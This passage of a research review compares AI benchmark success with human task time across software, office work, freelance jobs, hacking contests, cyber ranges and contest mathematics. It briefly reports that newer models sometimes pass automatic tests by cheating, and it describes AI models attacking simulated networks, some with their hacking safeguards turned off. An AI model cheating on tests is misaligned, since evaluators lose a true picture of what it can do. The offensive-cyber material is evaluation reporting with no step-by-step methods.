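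Four of the 15 solutions had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The researchers estimated that fixing a passing solution would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the maintainers had needed for the whole task.

The 38% success rate makes it harder to decide whose time to use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of about an hour, so the success curve predicts a success rate a little above 40% on tasks that take maintainers 1.3 hours, which is close to the actual result. If contractors had needed five times as long, their times would have predicted about 16%. Maintainers' times may therefore fit poorly on METR's own code partly because the scoring there was stricter, with maintainers judging the whole solution.

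METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a larger study. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs, or proposed changes to a project's code) for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The five AI systems ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the reviewers whether a person or an AI system had written a given change, and asked them to overlook missing tests.

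Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, and METR divided the AI acceptance rates by that figure to adjust for the disagreement. The adjusted rates were still, on average, 24 percentage points below the AI systems' pass rates on the automatic tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI solutions that passed. Some of the rejected solutions had only stylistic problems, while others broke other code or failed to fix the issue.

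The AI systems had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the systems were incapable of producing acceptable code. But their time horizons depended heavily on what counted as success. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions, and GPT-5 had horizons of 39 and 2 minutes. These horizons are imprecise because SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of task lengths.

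The gap may be wider for larger changes. The human solutions changed about 17 lines of code on average in the 2026 study and more than 500 in the 2025 study. Reviewers in the 2025 study rejected all four solutions that had passed, but if half of such solutions were acceptable, four rejections in a row would still happen about 6% of the time. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) cites a study of 33,000 AI-written pull requests in which the unmerged ones involved larger changes than the merged ones.

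Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that developers often write tests to check one particular change, and these tests can reject other valid solutions. This seems to be rare on SWE-bench Verified, whose makers screened the tests. METR's maintainers reviewed solutions that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found a valid solution for only one of those issues.

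Acceptance rates outside such experiments are hard to compare with these. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that developers merged 73.5% of the AI-written changes meant to restructure code in its sample, though many of the merged changes introduced new warnings from an automatic code checker. Rejection doesn't always reflect quality either. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that some maintainers reject AI-written code on principle, and that most pull requests marked as AI slop got no comment or review.

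Another problem with automatic scoring is that newer systems sometimes pass by cheating. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

### A fixed handicap or a second dimension

Messiness may divide AI time horizons by a constant factor. Horizons would then grow at the same rate on messy work as on clean work, but reach each length later. If judging the whole result divides the horizon by about six, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.5, AI is 2.6 doublings behind on work judged this way. That is about 18 months if horizons double every seven months, or 11 months at the faster rate METR has measured since 2023. Kwa and colleagues show that a constant factor matters less to a forecast than the growth rate.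 In their example, halving o1's horizon delays the arrival of AI that can do month-long tasks by 0.6 years, while halving the growth rate delays it by 4.8 years.

The other possibility is that messiness is a second dimension of difficulty, on which AI improves at a separate rate. There is good reason to expect this, because developers train AI systems extensively on tasks that a program can grade. METR noted in its January 2026 reply to critics that any automatically gradable task can become training material. Progress could therefore be slower on work that needs human judgment, though it could catch up if AI systems can judge such work well enough to provide the training signal themselves.

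AI systems made similar gains on messier and cleaner tasks up to May 2025, which suggests that messiness is a fixed handicap. METR's 2026 review of pull requests gives weak evidence for a second dimension. The share of pull requests that maintainers accepted rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the share that passed the tests (standard error 5.5). Among systems that were the best available when released, the difference was only 4.1 points (standard error 12.1).

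A reanalysis on the blog Entropic Thoughts found that a constant acceptance rate fits METR's data better than a rising one, and concluded that AI programming ability had not improved for over a year. A reply to the forum version, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, attributes part of this result to the mix of models METR tested. Five systems are too few to establish whether the rate is constant or rising, and the acceptance rate also misses some progress. It barely changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many of Opus 4's rejected solutions passed the tests and failed only on code quality.

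Later evidence points more towards a second dimension. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), when progress is easy to verify, AI systems can complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They are much weaker at tasks that require strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an adversary. But METR hasn't measured horizons for these weaker areas over time, so a large fixed handicap could also explain the contrast.

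In either case, messiness affects how much warning a developer gets. By the rough conversion above, a two-hour task with two extra points of messiness is about as hard for AI as a cleaner four-hour task. If a developer treats success at a clean task as a warning that AI may soon manage a dangerous, messier one, the warning will therefore come earlier than human time suggests. But a developer who relies on AI's failures at messy work may get no warning before AI can do a dangerous task whose results are easy to check. METR counts finding software vulnerabilities among the tasks where progress is easy to verify.

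## Office and freelance work: when duration says little

Nearly all of METR's tasks, clean or messy, are software or research work on a computer. Several groups have compared AI results with human time on work more typical of most jobs. In the largest comparison, Mertens and colleagues at MIT found that a task's length barely helps predict whether AI can do it.

### Six thousand written tasks

The tasks come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 filtered its 18,786 tasks down to the 11,768 on which it estimated a language model could save a worker at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote examples of each remaining task, about 150 words long and containing all the information needed to do it. In one example, a restaurant's till has failed and a waiter has to write three separate bills for a table of five. In another, a training specialist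 has to design a nine-month programme for future supervisors at a factory.

The answers, limited to 700 words each, came from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated five answers to each example, without knowing that AI had written them. They also estimated how long each example would take a person. The median estimate was 2.75 hours, and the middle 80% of estimates ranged from half an hour to 25 hours. The results published in July 2026 cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

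Ratings go from 1 to 9, according to what a manager would think of the answer. An answer rated 4 to 6 is useful after editing, a 7 is just good enough to use unedited, an 8 matches an average worker, and a 9 is better than that. A rating of 7 or higher counts as success, and the models succeeded 60% of the time.

Near that success rate, the study's slope of 0.27 means that success falls by about 6.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in human time. The fitted curve gives a success rate of 70% on five-minute tasks, 63% on one-hour tasks and 57% on ten-hour tasks. If a model succeeds at only one of two tasks, and one task is ten times as long as the other, this slope implies a 57% chance that the model succeeded at the shorter task. At METR's average slope, the chance is 88%.

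Here too, averaging makes the link between human time and the ratings look stronger. When Mertens and colleagues sorted the ratings into 10 groups by task length, a straight line explained 91% of the variation between the group averages. With 100 groups it explained 37%, and human time explains almost none of the variation between individual ratings.

The curve is so flat that the 50% time horizon means little, and its value depends almost entirely on the score required for success. For all models together, the horizon is about 100 hours if the required score is 7, 2.6 hours if it is 8, and a fraction of a second if it is 9.

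The slope differs between job families, O\*NET's broad groups of occupations. In roughly half of them it is clearly downward, at 0.14 to 0.39 per tenfold increase in task time. In the others, Mertens and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero, but some families have few ratings, so the true slope may not be zero. In an earlier round with about 17,000 ratings, the slope for legal work was 0.04 with a standard error of 0.32, which is compatible with anything from a moderate fall to a moderate rise.

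### Newer models improve at every length

Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks. The advantage of larger models over smaller ones shrank as tasks got longer, from about 0.47 in log-odds on five-minute tasks to 0.19 on hundred-hour tasks.

The leading models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% in spring 2024 to above 70% in summer 2025. Expressed as a time horizon, this is a doubling every 2.7 months, compared with METR's 131 days (about 4.3 months). Most of that speed comes from the flat curve of success rate against task length, on which a small gain in success moves the horizon a long way. The leading models gained about 0.41 in log-odds a year. With METR's steeper slope, the same gain would double the horizon only every 17 or 18 months. METR's doubling time implies a gain of about 1.7 in log-odds a year, roughly four times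 as much. Mertens and colleagues prefer to report success rates because the horizon's growth depends so heavily on the slope.

If the trend continues, the researchers expect the leading models to succeed at 88% to 97% of attempts on most of these tasks by 2030. Models would reach any given success rate on tasks ten times as long about nine months later. That delay is not much shorter than the 14 months implied by METR's doubling time, but there is less to warn about because nothing changes suddenly when AI "reaches" a task length.

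### METR's slope in the same units

Mertens and colleagues also re-estimated the slope on METR's data and got 1.08, or 0.99 without the shortest tasks. They don't state the unit, but it is presumably per tenfold increase in task time, because they use the figure unconverted in a simulation of their own model, which measures slope that way. METR's published average of 0.6 per doubling converts to 2.0 per tenfold increase, nearly twice as steep.

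| Slope | Per doubling | Per tenfold increase | Odds of success on a task ten times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's average | 0.6 | 2.0 | 7.3 times lower |
| METR's data, re-estimated by Mertens and colleagues | 0.33 | 1.08 | 2.9 times lower |
| METR's minimum for a meaningful horizon | 0.25 | 0.83 | 2.3 times lower |
| Text-based office tasks | 0.08 | 0.27 | 1.3 times lower |

The difference probably arises because METR fits a separate curve to each AI system and averages the slopes, while Mertens and colleagues fitted a single curve to all of them. METR's systems have horizons from seconds to hours, and combining such different systems flattens the curve. In the office data, allowing for differences between models hardly changes the slope. The gap between the two studies for a single AI system is therefore probably about sevenfold rather than fourfold.

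### Why the office slope is so flat

Errors in the human times could explain why the curve is so flat, since the times are guesses by people who did not do the task. Mertens and colleagues tested how large random errors would have to be to have this effect. They assumed a true slope of 1.08, added increasing random error to their workers' estimates, and refitted the curve each time. The slope fell to 0.27 only when the median error reached a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausibly large.

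This test is too easy to pass, because it treats the reported durations as correct and adds errors to them, when they already contain the workers' errors. A true slope of 1.08 would also shrink to about 0.27 if three quarters of the variance in the reported durations were error, and by a rough calculation that takes a median error of only a factor of about 2.4. The true durations of the middle 80% of tasks would then span a factor of 7, instead of the reported 50, which still seems too narrow for tasks that range from restaurant bills to leadership programmes. If the workers' estimates are instead as noisy as METR believes expert estimates to be, with 80% of them within a factor of four, correcting for the errors would roughly double the slope, to between 0.5 and 0.6 per tenfold increase in duration. Errors in the durations could therefore be a substantial part of the explanation, but METR's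 slope would still be three or four times as steep.

The limit on the models' output probably matters as much. The leadership programme is one of the study's examples of a week-long task. A person spending a week on it would presumably talk to managers, look into costs and write far more than 700 words, whereas the model gets the facts in the prompt and writes a summary. If the model's version leaves out much of the work that makes a task long for people, the task's length should be a poor guide to whether the model will succeed.

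Ratings could also flatten the curve, because mistakes are easier to see in some short tasks. One model put $6 on each of two restaurant bills for half a plate of calamari, when the whole plate cost $6 after the discount. A waiter could easily catch that error, but a weak training programme may look fine until someone runs it. Raters being lenient in general is a less convincing explanation, since the slope is just as flat when success requires a rating of 8 (0.26) and flatter when it requires a 9 (0.21). Careless raters don't seem to be the cause either. Mertens and colleagues threw out and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, and the slope is the same for raters who passed every attention check as for those who failed one.

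The effect of the screening by GPT-4 is less clear. It removed tasks on which a language model would be little help. If those were mostly long tasks, the remaining long ones are unusually easy for AI. But the 10% threshold was low, and nobody has rated AI answers to the removed tasks.

Mertens and colleagues favour the explanation that the kinds of work really differ. METR's tasks tend to have one correct result, whereas an office task may have many acceptable answers. This is plausible, but the field of work alone can't explain the difference. In the earlier round, computer and mathematical occupations had a slope of 0.25 per tenfold increase (standard error 0.09), about the same as other occupations and far below METR's 2.0. Some of those tasks, such as training staff to use new software, involve no programming, but the way the study posed and judged its tasks still seems to explain more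 of the flatness than their subject does.

### Finished work and real use

If the short written answers explain the weak link, it should be stronger where AI has to deliver the whole product. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested this with real slide decks, spreadsheets, drawings and other files. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, supplied tasks from their own jobs. Other experts then compared the AI system's product with the professional's, both unlabelled. On the 220 tasks used for these comparisons, the median human time was 5 hours and the longest was 100. The professionals reported these times, and reviewers checked them.

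The 2025 models won most often on tasks of up to two hours, and their win rate fell steadily as tasks got longer. This fits the idea that longer tasks get harder when AI has to do all of the work. But a win rate also depends on the human's product, and a professional who spends 40 hours on a task may produce work that is harder to beat. When other experts reviewed products on which GPT-5 had lost, only about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". The fall in win rates therefore does not necessarily mean that AI work became unusable on long tasks.

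Anthropic reported in January 2026 that in real use, too, its model Claude succeeds less often on requests that would take a human longer. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, success on requests sent through Anthropic's programming interface fell from roughly 60% for tasks under one hour to about 45% for tasks over five hours. If typical tasks in these two groups take 20 minutes and 10 hours, the slope is about 0.4 per tenfold increase in human time, which is closer to the MIT figure than to METR's. The evidence is weak because Claude itself estimated both the human times and the successes, and because customers are less likely to send a long task if they expect it to fail.

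*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has better data on human times and a stricter standard for AI work. It contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers who had already done the work for a client. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, games and data analysis. The people who did the work reported how many hours it took, and the median was 11.5. Human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI system's version as the commissioned work.

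In 2025 the best AI system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, too few to analyze what predicted success. Later systems succeeded often enough to allow this. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 2026 success rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. When the Center grouped the projects by how long they took humans, success rates were flat or rose slightly with length. It concluded that time horizons don't suit this kind of work.

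These percentages correspond to only about 38, 20 and 15 successful projects. Given how widely the human times vary, the slope for Fable 5 has a margin of error of about ±0.6 per tenfold increase in human time. A flat result is therefore clearly incompatible with METR's slope of 2.0, but compatible with the slope of 0.27 that Mertens and colleagues found and with no link between human time and success.

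Short answers can't explain the flat slope in the Remote Labor Index, because the AI systems had to deliver complete 3D models, videos and floor plans. The Center attributes it to the mix of work. A skilled professional can transcribe music or playtest a real-time game quickly, but the models still can't do either. They finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. If AI does badly at kinds of work that are quick for people, pooling all the kinds can hide a downward slope within each one. In the MIT data, comparing tasks only within the same occupation makes the slope flatter (0.17), so the mix of work isn't hiding a steeper one. Nobody has published the same check for the Remote Labor Index, and 38 successes across 23 categories of work would be too few for it.

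### Price in place of time

Many freelance jobs have a price but no recorded human time, so price could serve as a substitute for duration. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark contains more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, worth over $1 million in total. In some, the model writes code, for anything from small bug fixes to a feature worth $32,000. In others, it chooses between technical proposals. METR found no significant correlation between the price range of a job and the success of OpenAI's o1. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) summarises earlier results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which passed 26% of the coding jobs and 45% of the choices between proposals, and earned about 40% of the money. These results are consistent with METR's finding, because the model's share of the money would probably have been lower if the expensive jobs had been much harder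 for it.

METR had expected human time to correlate with AI success on these jobs, because they seem similar to other software tasks on which human time does predict success. In January 2026 a co-author of METR's time horizon study wrote that he still didn't know why there was no correlation.

Price is an imperfect guide to time because it also depends on the hourly rate, which varies with experience, location and bargaining. A client may pay a lot for a simple but urgent fix, and usually has to set the price before anyone knows how long the job will take. If hourly rates vary as much as hours do, in proportional terms, price reflects only half of the variation in human time. That would weaken a slope like METR's to about 1.0 per tenfold increase in price, which should still be detectable with hundreds of jobs. Either price tracks time even less closely than this, or human time itself predicts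 AI success less well on freelance software jobs than on METR's tasks. Timing people on the same jobs would show which explanation is right.

The other two benchmarks don't yet help with this question. GDPval gives each task a dollar value, but Patwardhan and colleagues calculated it by multiplying the estimated hours by the occupation's median wage, so within an occupation it adds no information beyond time. The Remote Labor Index has real prices, with a median of $200, but the Center compared the benchmark's 2026 results only with hours.

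## Hacking contests: first-solve time as a difficulty scale

Hacking contests record times automatically, whereas freelance platforms record a price for each job but rarely the hours. In a capture-the-flag contest, the organisers release a set of problems, each with a security flaw and a hidden piece of text called the flag. A team proves it has solved a problem by submitting the flag, so nobody has to judge the quality of its work. The contest website logs every submission, which shows when each problem was first solved. First-solve times range from minutes to more than a day.

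### The fastest of many teams

Because first-solve time comes from the fastest entrant, it falls as more teams compete, and a larger field can even reverse the order of two problems. Suppose security professionals typically take two hours on problem A, and 80% of them finish within a factor of three of that, which is the spread METR found for single timed attempts. Problem B typically takes one hour and offers no shortcuts, so 80% finish within a factor of 1.5. If times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and each team works at the speed of one randomly chosen professional, the typical first-solve times are:

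| Teams competing | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 10 | 33 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 100 | 15 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 1,000 | 8 minutes | 22 minutes |

A typical professional needs twice as long for problem A as for problem B, but A looks easier once ten teams compete because it has the wider spread in solve times. If both problems had the same spread, a larger field would shorten both first-solve times by the same factor without changing their order. A problem that depends on an idea a few people happen to know will tend to behave like A.

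Real contests distort first-solve times in other ways too. Several members of a team may work on a problem together, so a problem solved in one hour can take five hours of labour. But a short problem that the strong teams leave until the second day will get a long first-solve time.

Contests also differ a lot in size. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two contests held in March 2025, one in which 158 teams solved at least one problem and another in which 3,994 did. In the example above, moving problem A from the smaller contest to the larger one would cut its first-solve time by more than half.

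### Cybench and the 11-minute boundary

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) used first-solve time as a difficulty scale for AI. Its 40 tasks came from four professional-level contests and had first-solve times from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Eight language models made one attempt at each task, with at most 15 actions per attempt. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven. Together, the models solved 73% of the tasks with first-solve times of up to 11 minutes and none of the tasks with longer times.

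First-solve time orders the tasks well. The smallest numbers that give 73% are 8 solved tasks out of 11. If those are right, 32 tasks went unsolved, 29 of them above 11 minutes. Comparing each solved task with each unsolved one gives 256 pairs, and in at least 232 of them (91%) the solved task has the shorter first-solve time. For METR's tasks longer than a minute, the figure is about three pairs in four, but the comparison favors Cybench because its first-solve times span a factor of 747 and counting only pairs of a solved and an unsolved task leaves out many pairs of similar difficulty.

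Zhang and colleagues write that most attempts at tasks with first-solve times below 11 minutes succeeded, but their results support this only for the strongest model, if at all. The eight models had 31 successes between them, at most 35% of their attempts at these tasks.

The boundary was also less clear when the models got help. For each task, the researchers wrote a series of smaller questions leading up to the flag. With these as guidance, GPT-4o solved a task with a first-solve time of 52 minutes. It solved only seven tasks this way, so it must have failed at least five with first-solve times of 11 minutes or less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a different interface and the best of three attempts, solved a guided task that had taken the fastest team 2 hours 3 minutes. The contestants had no such guidance, so their times don't measure the difficulty of the guided tasks. The 52-minute task also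 came from a different contest from most of the short ones, so their times are hard to compare.

### After the boundary moved

When the US and UK government institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1, the models still failed all ten attempts at almost every Cybench task with a first-solve time above 40 minutes. By November 2025, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 82% of a subset of Cybench on a single attempt, a result Peters and Jack Payne cite in a research update. If tasks are evenly spaced on the logarithmic scale and the model solves them strictly in order of first-solve time, 82% would put the boundary between solved and failed tasks at about seven and a half hours. The average doesn't show whether the tasks Opus 4.5 failed were the ones with the longest first-solve times.

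Better models account for only part of this movement. The 2024 agent could take 15 actions and kept only the last three in memory. Petrov and Volkov report that on an easier set of contest problems, written for students, the published success rate was at most 40%. Their colleagues raised it to 92% with GPT-4o after working on the agent's instructions and tools for five weeks. A boundary measured with a weak agent is therefore a poor measure of what the underlying model could do.

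Results for individual tasks also contain exceptions. *CAI* (2025) lists an AI agent's times on problems from the training site Hack The Box next to the human first-solve times. One problem, labelled easy, took the fastest person 1 hour 5 minutes and the agent 6 minutes. Its first-solve time was far above the Cybench boundary of a year earlier, which would have predicted that the agent would fail. For this problem, the difficulty label was a better predictor than first-solve time, perhaps because no strong competitor hurried to solve an easy problem.

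Other exceptions come from an agent's tools. In the smaller of Petrov and Volkov's two contests, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code solved 19 of 20 problems. A week later, it solved 5 of 62 in the larger one. About two thirds of those 62 problems required interacting with another machine, which the agent's software wasn't designed to do, so it could fail them even if people solved them quickly. The best AI entry in the larger contest used different software and solved 20 problems.

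### Other clocks for the same kind of work

*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to 552 tasks from five collections. The tasks range from recalling part of a terminal command, which takes a second or less, to the longest task in Cybench. Only the 40 Cybench tasks had first-solve times. Peters, a software engineer, estimated times for most of the others with help from AI, and used Cybench tasks as reference points for the other two sets of contest problems. Each model made one attempt per task.

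The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% time horizon of six minutes, and horizons had doubled about every five months. The success curves had a McFadden pseudo-R² between 0.25 and 0.40, which Peters calls a good fit. This statistic is 1 − L₁/L₀, where L₁ is the log-likelihood of the observed results under the curve and L₀ is their log-likelihood if every task has the model's average success rate. It tends to be lower than an ordinary R², so it isn't comparable to METR's 0.80. As with METR's data, very short tasks probably improve the fit. Nearly two thirds of the tasks are single terminal commands that take people at most four minutes, and these tasks differ from the contest problems in format and scoring as well as length.

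Six minutes is about a tenth of the horizon METR had found for software. Hacking may be harder for AI because one wrong step can ruin an attempt without revealing what went wrong. But in a discussion of the results, Peters agreed that the first-solve times could explain much of the gap. This is plausible because, in the table of problems A and B, the fastest of 100 teams finishes A in about an eighth of the typical time.

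As a check, Petrov and Volkov's larger contest timed human teams from opening a problem to submitting the flag, which removes the waiting time, and did not rely on the single fastest team. By this measure, AI agents in March 2025 had a 50% horizon of about one hour. The paper describes this as the effort of a median participant, although its chart uses the top 1% of teams. The estimate keeps roughly the same order of magnitude whichever share of the top teams counts as expert.

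The agents in that contest were no newer than the models Peters tested, yet their time horizon was ten times as long. Much of the gap probably comes from how human time was measured. The agents also had an advantage. Their builders were competing for prizes, and one team spent about 500 hours on its software, while Peters limited models to 15 or 25 actions on contest problems.

In 2026 the safety research firm Lyptus Research published a larger study with ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452* lists the study's task collections: the five that Peters used, two built around flaws in real software, and a new set of 291 tasks.

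| Study | Human times | AI systems | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters | First-solve times for 40 tasks, mostly estimates for 512 | Models up to June 2025 | 6 minutes | 5 months |
| Petrov and Volkov | From opening a problem to submitting the flag | Contest agents, March 2025 | About 1 hour | Not estimated |
| Lyptus Research | Times for professional experts | Models up to early 2026 | About 3 hours | 5.7 months since 2024 |

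Going from six minutes to about three hours is roughly a 30-fold increase. Opus 4.6 came out about ten months after o3, one of the strongest models in the first study. At one doubling every 5.7 months, horizons should have grown by a factor of 3.4, which leaves a factor of about nine to explain. Some of that is because the two newest models were above the trend. The rest presumably comes from the change in human times, the new tasks and the larger budgets.

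The doubling times agree much better than the horizons do, as expected if first-solve times are too short by a similar factor on most tasks.

Such a factor can change the ranking across a mixed collection, though not within one contest. If some tasks have first-solve times and others have professional estimates, two equally hard tasks may be given times that differ eightfold. Peters reduced this problem by using Cybench as a reference for the other contest problems, though not for the terminal commands. The measures can still disagree. Zhang and colleagues judged one of the top-rated problems in a university contest collection to be about as hard as a Cybench task with a first-solve time of 45 minutes, while the estimates in Peters's study for that collection run up to six hours.

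For their follow-up, Peters and Payne planned to pay a security expert for time estimates and reconcile them with first-solve times for tasks that had both. Comparing the two before reconciling them would show directly how many pairs of tasks switch difficulty order between the two measures.

### Quick for people, hard for AI

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, relies on professionals instead of contest winners. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that experts did more than a third of the tasks in its suite under timed conditions, and that the times for the rest are expert estimates. AISI reports each model's time horizon, which is the human completion time of tasks the model solves at an 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that these horizons were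 doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

AISI nevertheless calls time horizons inexact predictors of performance. It finds that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard. Its results for the strongest models of spring 2026 support this. The suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 at five. Yet gentic news' *GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the tasks AISI rates as expert-level, and an earlier version of Mythos Preview 68.6%. Unless the test conditions differed a lot, GPT-5.5 failed more than a quarter of the time on tasks that specialists consider very hard, but hardly ever on the tasks that take them longest.

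The kind of skill a task requires may explain more of these inversions than the task's length does. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model averaged 100% success on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting software flaws, but only 52% on avoiding detection. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%, 85% and 51%. Progress on the first two kinds of task therefore did not predict progress on the third.

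Testers' limits on computing can make the link with human time look stronger than it is. If long tasks need more tokens, or small pieces of text, a fixed limit makes them harder for AI whether or not they require more skill. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 sometimes failed only one long task, and it solved that task on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. Without limits, success rates on the whole suite are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. In the Lyptus study, according to agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, giving GPT-5.3 Codex 10 million tokens on the tasks it had failed raised its horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That increase equals ten months of progress at the measured rate, although part of it comes from the second try.

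### Simulated networks

Contest problems usually test one skill in isolation. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) writes that AISI began to build cyber ranges, which are whole simulated networks, partly because contest problems lack realism, have limited complexity and represent defensive monitoring poorly. An AI system has to plan an attack on a range, carry out many steps and recover from failures.

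In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. A later version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. AISI did not use the ranges to estimate time horizons because it had only two.

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards against hacking switched off, solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives median times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra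 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

None of these figures measures how long a human would take. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI took five months to design, build and secure the network. Some news coverage compared the fastest run, at 5 hours 18 minutes, with those five months of human work, but an attacker might need far less time. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot put a precise number on the difference, so this assessment rests on the judgment of the specialists who designed Zero Energy.

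That judgment was right about the order, since models solved the weakly defended network first, but it was a poor guide to timing. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. By Thesis9's count, only about five months separated the two milestones. This is close to Barnett and Thiergart's fear that an easier test would give a correct warning but leave little time to act on it.

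The gap might have been longer under stricter conditions. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, and no security team was watching the network. Irregular, which tested GPT-6 Astra separately, found that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Two groups of specialists can evidently mean different things by a hardened system, and without a human time for either, their results can't be compared on a common scale. The next version of Zero Energy will at least separate two parts of the difficulty, with one test starting outside the network and another from a foothold inside it.

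## Contest mathematics: solve rates, ratings and fastest times

A contest mathematics problem comes with several human measures of difficulty, whereas nobody has timed a human attack on AISI's hardest network. Organisers decide beforehand where to place the problem in the exam, hundreds of students attempt it under a time limit, and coaches rate its difficulty afterwards. Researchers also test AI models on these problems, often within days of the contest, so the human measures can be compared with AI results as well as with each other.

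### How people rate contest problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading contest for school students. Contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to write proofs for three problems, and graders give each proof 0 to 7 points. Epoch AI (2025), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that each day typically has an easy, a medium and a hard problem. The encyclopaedia article *International Mathematical Olympiad* gives the jury's intended order, from easiest to hardest, as 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6. A problem's position is therefore an expert rating of its difficulty, made before any contestant has tried it.

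Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates problems individually. His scale, described in *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (Chen, 2025), runs from 0 to 60 in steps of 5. A problem rated 5 is the easiest that could appear at the IMO, and one rated 25 has medium difficulty. One rated 50 is "brutal", meaning only about five students or fewer solve it.

Chen checks the ratings against contestants' scores but warns that the scores can mislead. At the 2017 IMO, contestants averaged 2.3 points on problem 2 and 0.04 on problem 3, yet Chen rates both at 40. Graders gave generous partial credit on problem 2, which also took up so much time that few students seriously tried problem 3. Many of Chen's own students solve problem 3 when they get it by itself.

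The ratings have weaknesses too. Chen calls them personal opinions and tells readers not to take them seriously. Chen rates a long routine calculation as difficult because students make slips and run out of time, and assumes a well-trained student who hasn't seen any specialised result that would make the problem trivial. An AI model can calculate for much longer than a student and has read far more mathematics. Epoch AI describes a 2025 problem from the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a national contest with the same format as the IMO. Models recognised the problem's connection to Gabriel graphs, which the organisers probably didn't expect any contestant to do, but they still didn't solve it.

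### A combined scale

Art of Problem Solving, a company that prepares students for contests, rates types of contest problem on a scale from 1 to 10. Epoch AI used Chen's ratings to place individual Olympiad problems on this scale. The easier problems come from the AIME, a US contest in which every answer is a number. Epoch used only problems from 2025 to limit the risk that models had seen them in training.

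| Level | Problems | Best AI results in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | AIME problems 1 to 13 | Above 95% |
| 6 | AIME problems 14 and 15 | 69% (GPT-5) |
| 7 | USAMO and IMO problems that Chen rates 5 to 15 | Above 67% (GPT-5); experimental models solved all three from the IMO |
| 8 | USAMO and IMO problems that Chen rates 20 to 35 | Experimental models solved both from the IMO |
| 9 | USAMO and IMO problems that Chen rates 40 to 50 | No model solved either of the two problems |

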